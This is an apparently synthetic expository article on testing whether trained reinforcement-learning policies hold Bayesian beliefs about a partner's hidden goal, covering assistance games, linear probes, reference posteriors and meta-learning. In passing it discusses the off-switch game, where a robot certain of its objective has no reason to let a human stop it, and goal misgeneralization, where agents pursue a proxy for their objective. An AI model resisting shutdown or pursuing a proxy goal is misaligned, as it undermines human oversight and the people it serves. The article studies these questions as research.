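# Testing whether a trained policy holds beliefs about its partner's goals

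## Why look inside a policy for beliefs about another agent's goal

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed, and it is now usually a trained neural network. Many policies act alongside a human or artificial partner whose goal they cannot observe. For example, a game-playing assistant may see a person lay a row of bricks without knowing what house the person plans to build. To be useful, the assistant has to act as though it had some idea of what the person wants. This behavior alone doesn't show whether anything inside the network corresponds to that idea, but researchers can investigate the question because they can record and edit every number the network computes.

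Two different networks could produce the same helpful behavior. One keeps something like a running estimate of how likely each goal is, updated as the partner acts. The other has learned cues and habits that were rewarded during training, such as digging wherever someone has drawn an outline. The difference may not show until the environment changes.

### The assistance game

The usual formal setting for the problem is the assistance game, in which a human and a robot helper share one reward function but only the human knows what it is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the game by a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, a rule for how actions change the state, and a hidden parameter $\theta$ that encodes what the human wants. At the start, $\theta$ is drawn from a prior distribution that both players know,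 and only the human sees its value. After each pair of actions both players receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, so the human gains by teaching and the robot by learning, without a separate bonus for either.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a large game of this kind in a Minecraft-like world. The goal $\theta$ is the complete plan of a house on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, so there are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The reward is +1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each wrong one. For a coding assistant, $\theta$ could be the set of tests that the finished program should pass.

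The helper can only infer $\theta$ from what the human does. The posterior is the probability of each possible goal given the evidence so far, calculated with Bayes' rule. Suppose a stone house and a wooden house are equally likely at first. People who want the stone house lay a stone block first four times in five, and people who want the wooden house do so one time in five. After a single stone block, the posterior probability of the stone house is 80 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of policies exists in which the helper's action depends only on the current state and its posterior over $\theta$, so the helper needs no other information from the past.

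The paper's small example illustrates this dependence. A human values each paperclip at $\theta$ and each staple at $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and the robot can make 90 of either item or 50 of both. If $m$ is the mean of the robot's posterior over $\theta$, the three options have expected values of $90m$, $90(1-m)$ and 50, so making both is best only when $m$ is between 4/9 and 5/9. Only the mean matters in this last step of the game. A robot that is sure the human is indifferent and a robot that has no idea what the human prefers will both make 50 of each, so an observer could not tell them apart by what they make.

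The theorem establishes what would suffice for optimal play, but it does not imply that a network trained by trial and error will compute a posterior.

Some researchers also want this kind of uncertainty because it bears on human control. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a human stop it. If the robot is unsure whether the plan is good for the human, and the human mostly stops bad plans, the human's decision carries information the robot lacks, so waiting for that decision has positive value. A robot that is certain of the human's preferences has no such reason to wait. The argument also requires a human who chooses fairly well. For example, a car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. Within those limits, *The Off-Switch Game*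 concludes that an appropriate level of uncertainty about objectives makes machines safer.

That conclusion holds for an agent that has the uncertainty and acts on it, but it may not hold for a network that has only learned to pause at some familiar sign, because that network will carry on when the sign is missing. Ordinary training may not produce the uncertainty either. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of tuning assistants on people's ratings of their responses, discourages clarifying questions and does nothing to keep a model uncertain about what the user wants.

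### What behaviour leaves open

Watching what a policy does isn't enough to tell whether it holds beliefs about its partner's goal. A helper that waits for instructions, or asks before acting, looks as if it is weighing possible goals, but it may be holding back for another reason. In the Minecraft game, Laidlaw and colleagues first trained assistants with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the resulting policies built little or nothing. An observer could have thought they were waiting to learn what their partner wanted. Laidlaw and colleagues instead explain that most block placements early in training were wrong and reduced the reward, so the network learned to leave blocks alone.

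An agent can also ask for help for equally shallow reasons. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the far right during training but could be anywhere during testing. They then trained two controllers on the test levels to decide at every step whether to follow the original agent or hand over to an expert. Both controllers scored far above every other method of deciding when to ask, but they had learned different things, which the scores alone would not have shown. The controller that received the raw image asked on 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the original agent's internal representation, and it asked more often without the coin (13.4 per cent of steps) than with it (6.1 per cent). Ledges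 prompted its requests, because coins often lay on ledges and the internal representation seems to have held no information about the coin itself.

In some cases the shortcut and the belief agree by mathematical necessity. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that watches a human choose repeatedly among options ("arms") with unknown payoffs, and that may override each choice. When the human knows the best arm and only occasionally slips, the robot can pull whichever arm the human has chosen most often, and its expected total loss stays finite however long the game lasts. If all arms are equally likely to be best beforehand and the slips fall evenly on the others, the most-chosen arm is also the one that a Bayesian posterior favours, so a robot that counts and a robot that holds a posterior over arms would make identical choices. Their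 choices diverge when the human is still learning. Chan and colleagues proved that the counting rule can then leave both players permanently choosing an inferior arm, whereas a robot that allows for the human's learning explores on the human's behalf.

A model can also recognise something without acting on it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten language models, none newer than GPT-4.1, questions that could be read in several ways. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models identified the ambiguous ones reasonably well, often 60 to 80 per cent of the time. But when told to answer the questions, they typically did so in over 95 per cent of cases, and no model asked a clarifying question more than about 5 per cent of the time. Supporting passages made the models more likely to call a question unambiguous, apparently because having a passage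 signalled that an answer existed.

Newer models ask more, though unevenly. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), models had to act on ambiguous instructions about which piece to place. GPT-5 asked for clarification on 16.7 per cent of turns with images and 23.8 per cent of turns with text, while the later GPT-5.5 asked on 6.2 per cent and 8.8 per cent. With images, GPT-5 asked twice as often on turns where a human worker had placed the wrong piece as on turns where the worker had placed the right one. We would expect this pattern from a model that weighs the candidate pieces, but also from one that reacts to some surface feature of confusing instructions.

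Better behavioural experiments rule out some shortcuts. A tester can move the coin, remove the ledges, or vary the number of unknowns in a request. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a case in which a model should ask the user for the values of unknown variables, and each of the ten examples in its prompt has two unknowns. "Ask about whatever is unknown" and "ask two questions" fit those examples equally well, but a request with one unknown would distinguish them. However, each new situation rules out only the shortcuts that the tester thought of. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the world is fully observable, the agent maximises utility optimally and generalises perfectly, and the observer can design environments at will.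 Trained networks seldom act optimally or generalise perfectly. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that keep their skills in new settings but pursue the wrong goal, and concludes that optimising a policy for an objective does not guarantee that the policy will pursue that objective rather than a proxy for it.

### Reading a network's internal state

Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way from input to output. When a network receives a picture of a kitchen, each layer turns the previous layer's numbers into a new list, perhaps a few hundred long. A different picture produces different activations, but the weights set during training stay the same.

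A recurrent network has a memory, called its hidden state, made up of activations it carries from one step to the next. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) trained such networks to play Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Each network's hidden state was 128 numbers, which it recomputed at every step from their previous values and the current view. If a partner was slow to fetch onions a minute ago and nothing on the screen now shows it, only the hidden state can hold that information.

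Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, instead have a residual stream, a term used in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The residual stream is a running vector at each position in the text. It starts as the embedding of the word or word fragment at that position, and every layer reads from it and adds its own result. In the request "pass me the cup", an early layer might add information about "pass" to the vector at "cup", and a later layer could use it there. Whatever a layer writes persists unless another layer removes it, so the residual stream is a natural place to look for a belief.

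The basic tool for looking inside a policy is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) compared to a thermometer in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. The experimenter records the network's activations and fits a linear map that predicts some quantity of interest from them. To test for "the partner wants the stone house", the probe multiplies each activation by a fitted weight and adds up the results, and a high total indicates that the partner wants the stone house. Probing doesn't change the network. If the prediction succeeds on fresh data, the quantity is decodable. This is a modest result, because information can be decodable without any training. When Alain and Bengio probed an untrained image classifier, its random layers reduced the error in recognising handwritten digits from 8 per cent to 2 per cent.

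Researchers built networks with beliefs about other agents well before they looked for such beliefs in networks trained for something else. The best-known early system, from *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) by Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues, was trained on the behaviour of simulated agents in small grid worlds to predict what each would do next. One module summarised an agent's character from its past episodes, a second summarised its state of mind in the current episode, and a third made the predictions. *Machine Theory of Mind* likens the trained weights to a prior over agents and the summary of a particular agent to a posterior. The system learned to infer agents' goals and to account for their false beliefs about their surroundings. Engineers still build belief modules into agents. For example, *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) gives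 a cooperative agent a separate module, with its own training signal, for beliefs about a partner that may be out of sight.

The Overcooked agents of Mon-Williams and colleagues had a generic recurrent network and a reward for soup, and were not explicitly trained to model their partners. Linear probes could nevertheless read from the hidden state how fast a partner was at each of two tasks. Speed is a skill, so this does not show that the agents tracked goals. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) does report information about goals in a transformer that learned to predict records of goal-directed behaviour without subgoal labels. Probes identified the current subgoal with an accuracy that rose from 30 per cent in the early layers to about 50 per cent in deeper ones. A designer who builds a module to hold a belief knows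 where that belief is meant to be, but when a belief arises without such a module, its existence, location and form are all open questions.

### Four claims about a policy's beliefs

"The policy has a belief about its partner's goal" can mean any of four things:

1. Information about the goal is present in the activations.
2. That information has the graded form of a posterior, so that a 60 per cent chance of the stone house and a 95 per cent chance leave different traces.
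3. The policy's actions depend on that information.
4. The policy treats it as uncertainty about its own objective.

Linear probes can provide evidence about whether a belief is present in a network, provided that the experimenter compares them with suitable controls. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) shows why the controls matter. Its transformers learned to predict sequences almost as well as a Bayesian predictor, and a probe recovered the correct beliefs about the hidden source with an $R^2$ (the share of variance that the probe accounts for) of 0.925 in the easiest setting and 0.777 in the hardest. But probes did not reliably recover these beliefs better from trained networks than from untrained ones, so training may have had little to do with the information the probe found.

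Decoding the most likely goal from a network's activations doesn't show that its beliefs are graded, since the network could encode its best guess and discard the probabilities. The experimenter has to compute the correct posterior for each history and check whether the activations reproduce it, including intermediate values. With three options, each posterior is a point in a triangle, called the simplex. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on sequences from a source with three hidden states, for which the correct posteriors form an intricate fractal inside that triangle. They found the same fractal, up to a linear map, in the network's residual stream. The hidden states belonged to an abstract process rather than a partner, but the same test can be applied to beliefs about a partner's goal.

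Testing whether a policy's actions depend on a belief requires changing the candidate belief inside the network and checking whether the actions change as the new belief would require. Decoding the belief accurately does not establish that dependence. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) examined two robot policies, $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7, that often went for the wrong object even though probes identified the object in the instruction with essentially perfect accuracy. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), a probe read the correct belief from the language model OLMo-2-1B, but steering failed even when the whole residual vector was replaced. A probe can also find the wrong directions in a network that does use the belief. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted two probes to the transformer of Shai and colleagues. The more accurate probe had about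 a fortieth of the other's decoding error, but edits along its directions barely changed the output. Edits with the less accurate probe changed the output nearly as theory predicted.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sorts evidence about machine cognition into behavioural, representational and mechanistic levels, and reports that representational and mechanistic evidence is mostly missing for language models acting as agents. Whether a policy has a belief about its partner's goal, and whether that belief comes in degrees, are representational questions, while whether its behaviour depends on the belief is a mechanistic one. The claim that the policy is uncertain about its own objective does not fit neatly into any of the three levels. A poker player can estimate what an opponent is after, and use the estimate in every hand, without doubting their own goal. To test for uncertainty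 about the objective, an experimenter would have to establish what role the belief about the partner plays. For instance, they could make that belief less certain and check whether the policy then accepts correction about what it should be doing, or only predicts the partner differently. The system in *Machine Theory of Mind* inferred the goals of the agents it watched, but its own objective did not depend on them, because its training rewarded accurate prediction whatever those goals were.

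## Computing the posterior the policy ought to hold

The experimenter first computes the reference posterior, which is the probability an ideal observer would assign to each goal given the evidence. This observer knows how often each goal occurs and how a partner with each goal behaves, but must see only what the policy saw. If a wall hid the partner from the policy for ten steps, the partner's behavior during those steps cannot count as evidence.

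### Bayes' rule and the noisy-rational partner

Let $b(g)$ be the probability of goal $g$ before the partner's next action. When the partner takes action $a$ in state $s$, the new probability is

$$b'(g) = \frac{b(g)\,P(a \mid s, g)}{\sum_{g'} b(g')\,P(a \mid s, g')}.$$

The numerator multiplies the old probability by the likelihood, which is the chance that a partner with goal $g$ would have taken that action. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. The result becomes $b(g)$ for the next action. The helper's own actions change the state but provide no evidence about the partner's goal, because the helper chose them without knowing that goal.

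The likelihood has to come from a model of the partner. The usual choice is the noisy-rational model, also called Boltzmann-rational:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a'))}.$$

Here $Q_g(s,a)$ is the total reward that a partner with goal $g$ can expect after taking action $a$. The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the partner picks better actions. At $\beta = 0$ the partner chooses at random, and when $\beta$ is large the partner almost always takes the best action. The formula depends only on the product of $\beta$ and $Q_g$, so a value of $\beta$ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes the model as widely used in shared autonomy, where a person and a robot control one device together. Its version rewards progress toward the goal and subtracts the effort of movement.

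The Q-values usually come from planning software. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) scores how efficient the observed actions would be for each goal and turns the scores into likelihoods with a Boltzmann distribution. A crude planner can ruin the result. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) showed people a figure collecting keys and unlocking doors to reach one of four gems. Goal inferences based on a proper planner correlated with people's judgements at 0.93. Inferences that assumed the figure always moves closer to its gem correlated at only 0.17, because that assumption cannot explain a detour to fetch a key.

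### An example with three goals

Suppose a partner in a kitchen wants one of three dishes, all equally likely at first. The ingredients for dish A are on the left and those for dish C are on the right, while dish B can be started on either side. At each step the partner goes left or right. If the partner wants A, going left has a Q-value of 2 and going right has a Q-value of 0. These values are reversed for C, and the two actions have equal values for B. With $\beta = 1$, a partner who wants A goes left with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 0.88. The probability of going left is 0.50 for B and 0.12 for C.

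After one left, Bayes' rule gives (0.59, 0.33, 0.08) for A, B and C. The probability of B doesn't change, because a left is as probable under B as it is on average across the three dishes. Further lefts lower it, and after four in a row the probability of A is 0.91. A partner who wants A or C produces a left followed by a right with probability 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.1, while a partner who wants B does so with probability 0.25. The posterior after that pair is therefore (0.23, 0.54, 0.23).

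With $\beta = 3$, the same left and right steps raise the probability of B to 0.98. They nearly rule out A and C, because a partner who wants A now goes right only about once in 400 steps. The partner's actions, the goals and the prior are unchanged, so the large difference in belief comes entirely from the assumption about how often the partner slips.

To turn these beliefs into decisions, suppose the helper earns +1 for serving the right dish and −1 for serving a wrong one. It can also ask, which yields 0.8 after the penalty for interrupting. If the most likely dish has probability $p$, serving it has an expected payoff of $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$. This exceeds 0.8 only when $p$ is above 0.9, so the helper should serve the dish in that case and otherwise ask.

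| Partner's actions | Posterior (A, B, C), β = 1 | Best move | Posterior (A, B, C), β = 3 | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One left | 0.59, 0.33, 0.08 | Ask | 0.67, 0.33, 0.00 | Ask |
| Four lefts | 0.91, 0.09, 0.00 | Serve A | 0.94, 0.06, 0.00 | Serve A |
| One left, one right | 0.23, 0.54, 0.23 | Ask | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | Serve B |

An experimenter could also use the threshold later to choose edits to a candidate belief that should change the action. Raising the probability of A from 0.60 to 0.80 should leave the helper asking, but raising it from 0.80 to 0.95 should make it stop asking.

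### Which goals, and whose prior

The list of goals limits what the posterior can express. Suppose the kitchen also offers a dish D, as common as the others, whose ingredients are on the left like those of A. The probability of A then cannot exceed 0.5, however many lefts the helper sees, so the helper would be right to keep asking. An experimenter who omitted D from the list would expect the helper to serve A after four lefts and would mistake its caution for a failure. If A and D call for the same help, it makes sense to merge them into one goal. Nobody could list all the possible houses in the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues. Their assistant's network instead predicts which of ten block types belongs at each location.

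The prior should be the distribution from which training drew the goals, since that is what the policy could learn. If dish A had been the goal in half of the training episodes and B and C in a quarter each, the posterior probability of A after three lefts would be 0.92, and a well-trained helper would serve it one step earlier than equal priors would justify. Laidlaw and colleagues drew their goals from a dataset of houses, so a good assistant in their game should expect walls and roofs before the human has placed a block.

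Many studies use a uniform prior, but the result depends on what the prior is uniform over. Ying and colleagues also asked their observers to rate statements about what the figure believed, such as that a red key was in box 1. If every arrangement of keys is equally likely, "in box 1 or box 2" has a higher prior probability than "in box 1", because it is true in more arrangements. The model fitted people's ratings better when each statement started at 50 per cent (a correlation of 0.92, against 0.86). The same problem arises with goals, since a prior that is uniform over recipes gives more weight to kinds of meal that have more recipes.

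Most work on goal inference also assumes that the partner's goal stays fixed. In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) note that people often switch goals partway through a task, and they describe a cooking robot built to detect this. The robot tracks several subsets of the person's past actions that might still be relevant, and infers a switch when none of them fits any single recipe. In a Bayesian reference, the experimenter can include a chance that the goal changes between actions. If the partner in the example has a one in ten chance of changing to another dish before each new action, the posterior for A is only 0.86 after four lefts and takes six to pass 0.9. Recent actions then count for more than old ones, so the posterior also depends on the order of the evidence, which a later test uses.

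### Scripted and human partners

The likelihoods are easiest to obtain when the policy trained with a scripted partner. The experimenter can read the partner's action probabilities from the script, or query them for each goal if the partner is a network. This requires no theory of rationality, and the reference posterior is accurate as long as the arithmetic is correct.

A human partner has no script that supplies the likelihoods, so they have to come from a model of human behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 episodes and measured how well several models predicted their actions, using cross-entropy, which is lower for better predictions. A builder trained by reinforcement learning to approximate Boltzmann rationality scored 12.23 on people building alone. A network trained to imitate people scored 1.89. A hybrid that planned ahead but started from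 imitated habits scored 1.98 and built at about the speed of a person, which the pure imitator did not. Laidlaw and colleagues used the hybrid to train the assistant they later tested with people. A reference for that assistant should take its likelihoods from the hybrid, even though the imitator predicts people slightly better, because the assistant learned from the hybrid's behaviour. A reference based on real people would instead measure how well the assistant's beliefs suit the people it meets after training.

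One can also keep the noisy-rational model and fit its parameters. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) fitted them to 1,968 cursor movements with known targets. Setting $\beta$ to 10 gave the lowest combined error in direction and speed. On 194 movements not used for fitting, the model, after some smoothing and recalibration, identified the right target 74.6 per cent of the time when the cursor had covered a quarter of its path, and 98.7 per cent at three quarters.

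Fitting $\beta$ helps less when people err in a consistent direction. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) simulated people with systematic biases, such as caring too little about later rewards, and inferred what they wanted with $\beta$ fixed at 1, with a fitted $\beta$, and with the true model of the bias. Fitting $\beta$ was useful but could not always capture the biased behaviour. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that inference was far worse when the robot wrongly assumed noisy rationality than when it modelled the biases correctly. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a reward at the bottom of a grid because the one at the top lies beyond their planning horizon. An observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the bottom reward can't be much worse than the top one.

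Two theoretical results are more encouraging. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the noisy-rational model is robust to many kinds of error about the person, whereas a model that assumes optimal behaviour is robust to none. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows that, under mild assumptions about people, the error in the inferred reward grows at most linearly with the error in the human model. This is consistent with the findings on bias, because the bound is small only when the human model is already close to the person, and a model that plans to the end is far from a person who plans four steps ahead.

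People with the same goal may pursue it in different but individually consistent ways. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) offers a partner model that covers systematically suboptimal behaviour and adapts to the individual over a short episode. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) give each goal a bank of policies, such as several orders in which a cook might add the ingredients of an omelette, and average the action probabilities over the bank. Their formula weights every policy equally at every step, which can give the wrong posterior if each partner sticks to one policy. Suppose that half of the partners who want dish B always go left and the other half always go right. The average probability of going left is still 0.50 at each step, so after one left and one right the formula gives B a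 probability of 0.54. The correct probability is zero, because no partner who wants B ever mixes the two. After four lefts, the formula gives A a probability of 0.91 when it should be 0.55. An exact reference therefore has to track both the partner's goal and the policy they are following.

### Partners who know they are watched

A person who knows that a helper is trying to learn may choose actions for what they reveal. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call such a person pedagogic, and call one who simply pursues the goal literal. They proved that, in any game where both players share a payoff, a robot that reads a literal person as pedagogic never does better than a robot that reads a pedagogic person as literal. The proof assumes that a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal person when paired with a robot that expects a literal person. It also assumes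 that each robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it expects, so a literal person does at least as well with that robot as with one that expects teaching.

Milli and Dragan also reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people crossed small grids with tiles that could be safe or dangerous. Some only collected points, while others knew that a learner would study their path. The literal reading recovered the rewards at least as well as the pedagogic reading in both groups, although its advantage among the teachers was not statistically significant. One likely reason is that people given the same task did not all behave the same way. The pedagogic model fit better for only 70 per cent of those asked to teach, while the literal model fit better for 89.7 per cent of the others.

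The choice of reading can matter more than the choice of $\beta$. After one left in the kitchen example, the probability of A can't rise above 2/3 however rational the partner is, because even a perfectly rational partner who wants B goes left half the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, prove that such a ceiling exists whenever an action is optimal for more than one goal. In their block-building game with two possible shapes, a robot whose prior on the true shape is below 1/3 may build the wrong one whatever the human does. If the robot instead assumes that the human picks actions to be informative, the same single action can make it nearly certain of the shape. In the kitchen, a single choice between left and right can't identify one of three dishes, but a partner who wanted B might alternate on purpose, and an observer who expected this would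 give B a probability much higher than 0.54 after a left and a right.

For a trained policy, the right reading depends on the partner it trained with. A scripted partner that ignores the helper should be read literally. A partner network that learned together with the helper may have developed signals, so its likelihoods must be computed from its own policy, including how that policy responds to the helper.

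### Exact and approximate inference

When there are few goals, the experimenter can enumerate them. Ying and colleagues listed every combination of gem and hidden key positions, gave each a starting weight, multiplied the weight by the likelihood of every observed action, and divided by the total. Because their puzzle was deterministic, this gave the exact posterior under their model. The method also inferred the partner's beliefs together with their goals, which is necessary because actions depend on both. In a household scene from *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024), Emily walks past a wine glass that she can see and later heads toward a closed microwave. That is evidence that she wants something else, such as a cupcake, but only if she thinks the microwave may contain one.

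Larger problems need approximations. Jin and colleagues used a language model trained on records of household activity to estimate how likely each action was under each hypothesis, and left the rest to Bayes' rule. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, went further and trained a model to output several hypotheses with their probabilities directly. Its reward was

$$\mathbb{E}_{m \sim q}\left[\log P(\text{actions} \mid m)\,P(m)\right] + H(q),$$

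where $q$ is the model's distribution over hypotheses $m$ about the person's mental state, and the entropy $H(q)$ is larger when the distribution is more spread out. If $q$ can range over all hypotheses, the exact posterior maximises this reward. Without the entropy term, the best strategy is to put everything on the likeliest hypothesis, so that (0.23, 0.54, 0.23) would become certainty about dish B. The term made a large practical difference: helpers using the full method sped up simulated household tasks by 19.1 per cent, against 5.2 per cent for those trained without it.

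An approximate reference can be wrong too. The model of Zhang and colleagues spreads all its probability over the few hypotheses it generates, so any other goal gets zero. The block predictions of Laidlaw and colleagues also come from a trained network, so comparing a policy with them means comparing two networks. It is safer to check the approximation on a version of the task small enough for enumeration before relying on it in the full task.

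### When the reference is wrong

Suppose a policy was trained with a scripted partner whose $\beta$ was 3, and it holds exactly the right posterior. After the partner moves left once and right once, the policy assigns dish B a probability of 0.98, but an experimenter who assumes $\beta = 1$ will compute a reference probability of 0.54. The network will look overconfident, and its decision to serve B will look like a mistake. Conversely, an overconfident network can look well calibrated if the reference uses too high a $\beta$.

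A network may also depart from the posterior because doing so earns it more reward. Farhadi and colleagues trained a controller that decided how much to help, using beliefs from their fitted goal model. With the goal model frozen, the cursor reached its target in 81.5 per cent of trials. When they also trained the goal model on the reward, success rose to as much as 94.9 per cent. They report that beliefs trained only to fit the movements could be well calibrated and still make the controller step in at the wrong times. In principle, a controller that makes the best use of a correct posterior gains nothing from distorting it, so the improvement suggests that the fitted model was wrong about the users or that the controller couldn't make full use of an accurate belief. Either could happen inside a trained policy, and the experimenter couldn't tell which from a poor match with the reference.

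Comparing several references can narrow down the explanations. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) studied the effect of wrong assumptions about a person's rationality, using two measures that apply here. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the beliefs that two assumptions produce, which is zero when the beliefs agree. In the kitchen example, the divergence of the $\beta = 3$ belief from the $\beta = 1$ belief is 0.08 after one left and 0.52 after a left and a right. Telling which reference a network follows therefore requires histories with mixed evidence. The other measure is regret, the reward lost by acting on the wrong belief. After a left and a right, a helper that assumes $\beta = 1$ when the true value is 3 will ask and lose about 0.16, while a helper that assumes 3 when the true value is 1 will serve B and lose about 0.71.

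When the true goals are known, the experimenter can also score each reference by the probability it assigns to them. This score is a better guide than the partner model's accuracy in predicting actions, because the two measures can disagree. Milli and Dragan constructed an example with two goals, three actions and nine observations. One partner model made the observed actions four times as probable as a second model did, but the second gave the true goals a higher joint probability (0.148 against 0.125). This reversal depends on a wrong prior. Both calculations treat the goals as equally likely, although one occurs twice as often as the other in the data, and the second model's errors happen to compensate. With the correct prior, the model that predicts actions better also infers goals better. An experimenter who tunes the partner model while keeping a wrong prior may therefore make the reference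 worse.

A linear probe can rescale its output to fit the reference, so the comparison should not rest on scale alone. The relative weights of different pieces of evidence are harder for a probe to reproduce. When the question is whether the partner wants A or B, one move right counts about two and a half times as much against A as one move left counts for it if $\beta$ is 1, and nearly eight times as much if $\beta$ is 3. An experimenter who doesn't know the partner's $\beta$ can estimate it from the partner's behaviour. If they instead choose the value that best matches the network's activations, they have to test the match on new episodes, because with enough candidate references, one will fit almost any network.

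## Checking that training gave the policy a reason to hold a belief

Training may never have rewarded the policy for holding the reference posterior. If every partner in training wanted the same dish, or if asking earned almost as much reward as serving the right one, a network could earn nearly full reward without tracking what its partner wanted. An experimenter who then found no posterior would have learned more about the training task than about what networks do when a task requires a belief. So it makes sense to work out what the task rewarded before looking inside the policy.

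### Why training over many goals favours Bayesian behaviour

Meta-learning means training one network on many related tasks so that it learns to adapt to a new one from experience. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why a network with memory should then approach Bayesian inference. At the start of each episode, the trainer draws a hidden variable $\theta$ from a prior and generates the episode from it. The network never receives $\theta$. In a prediction task, its expected loss is

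$$-\sum_{\tau} P(\tau)\log \pi(\tau), \qquad P(\tau)=\sum_{\theta}P(\theta)\,P(\tau\mid\theta),$$

where $\tau$ is a sequence of observations and $\pi(\tau)$ is the probability the network gives it. The loss is lowest when $\pi$ equals $P$, and the network's forecast of the next observation is then

$$\pi(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_{\theta}P(\theta\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid\theta,x_{<t}).$$

The first factor in the sum is the posterior. A network that minimises the loss therefore predicts as if it had applied Bayes' rule, although nobody computed a posterior during training. Its weights stay fixed within an episode, so its memory has to hold any information it uses from earlier in the episode.

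Coin tossing is a simple case. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the best forecast of the probability of heads after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses is $(h+1)/(n+2)$, so a forecaster only needs to remember the numbers of heads and tails. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory states in two dimensions. The plot closely resembled the lattice formed by the two counts, where heads then tails leads to the same point as tails then heads.

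The argument carries over to assistance games. Laidlaw and colleagues note that finding the best helper for a human whose policy is fixed amounts to solving a single-agent problem with a hidden state, which here includes the human's goal. But learning from reward is harder than learning to predict, because the policy has to improve its actions while it learns to interpret their results. The argument also assumes that the network can represent the optimal solution, that training finds it, and that the memory is large enough. Even if these assumptions hold, the loss doesn't push the network to discard information it doesn't need, and the network's behaviour on histories unlike those in training depends on how well it generalises.

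This establishes that an optimal network behaves like a Bayesian. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, asks what a merely good network must have inside it, and answers by reducing prediction to bets. Suppose an agent bets on whether an event will happen, and the event has probability $p$. Let $m=|p-\tfrac12|$, and let $w$ be the chance that the agent bets on the less likely side. The share of the achievable success that it gives up is

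$$\delta = w\cdot\frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

If $p$ is 0.9, an agent that gives up no more than 5 per cent can bet wrongly at most 6 per cent of the time. Suppose two histories are equally common, and one makes the event 90 per cent likely while the other makes it 10 per cent likely. A network whose memory is identical after both must bet the same way after both, so its chances of betting wrongly after each history add up to one, and it gives up 44 per cent on average. To perform well, the network must therefore have different memories after the two histories. This requirement is much weaker when the odds are close to even. If $p$ is 0.55, the same 5 per cent allowance lets the agent bet wrongly up to 28 per cent of the time. As Nayebi points out, no theorem of this kind can force an agent to make a distinction that its tasks never test.

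### How closely trained networks match a Bayesian

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, all with known optimal solutions. The prediction tasks included forecasting coin tosses and draws from a bell curve. Each episode lasted 20 steps and used newly drawn parameters. After training, the recurrent networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agent, which earns the most reward that the prior and the evidence allow. Separate training runs also converged on that behaviour in similar ways.

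Comparing the systems' internal states was harder. Mikulik and colleagues gave the trained network and the Bayesian agent the same histories, and reduced the network's state to as many dimensions as the agent's. They then trained one small neural network to translate the trained network's states into the Bayesian agent's, and another to translate back. They scored each translation by how close it came to the correct state, and by whether the receiving system, started from the translated state, produced the same output as the original system.

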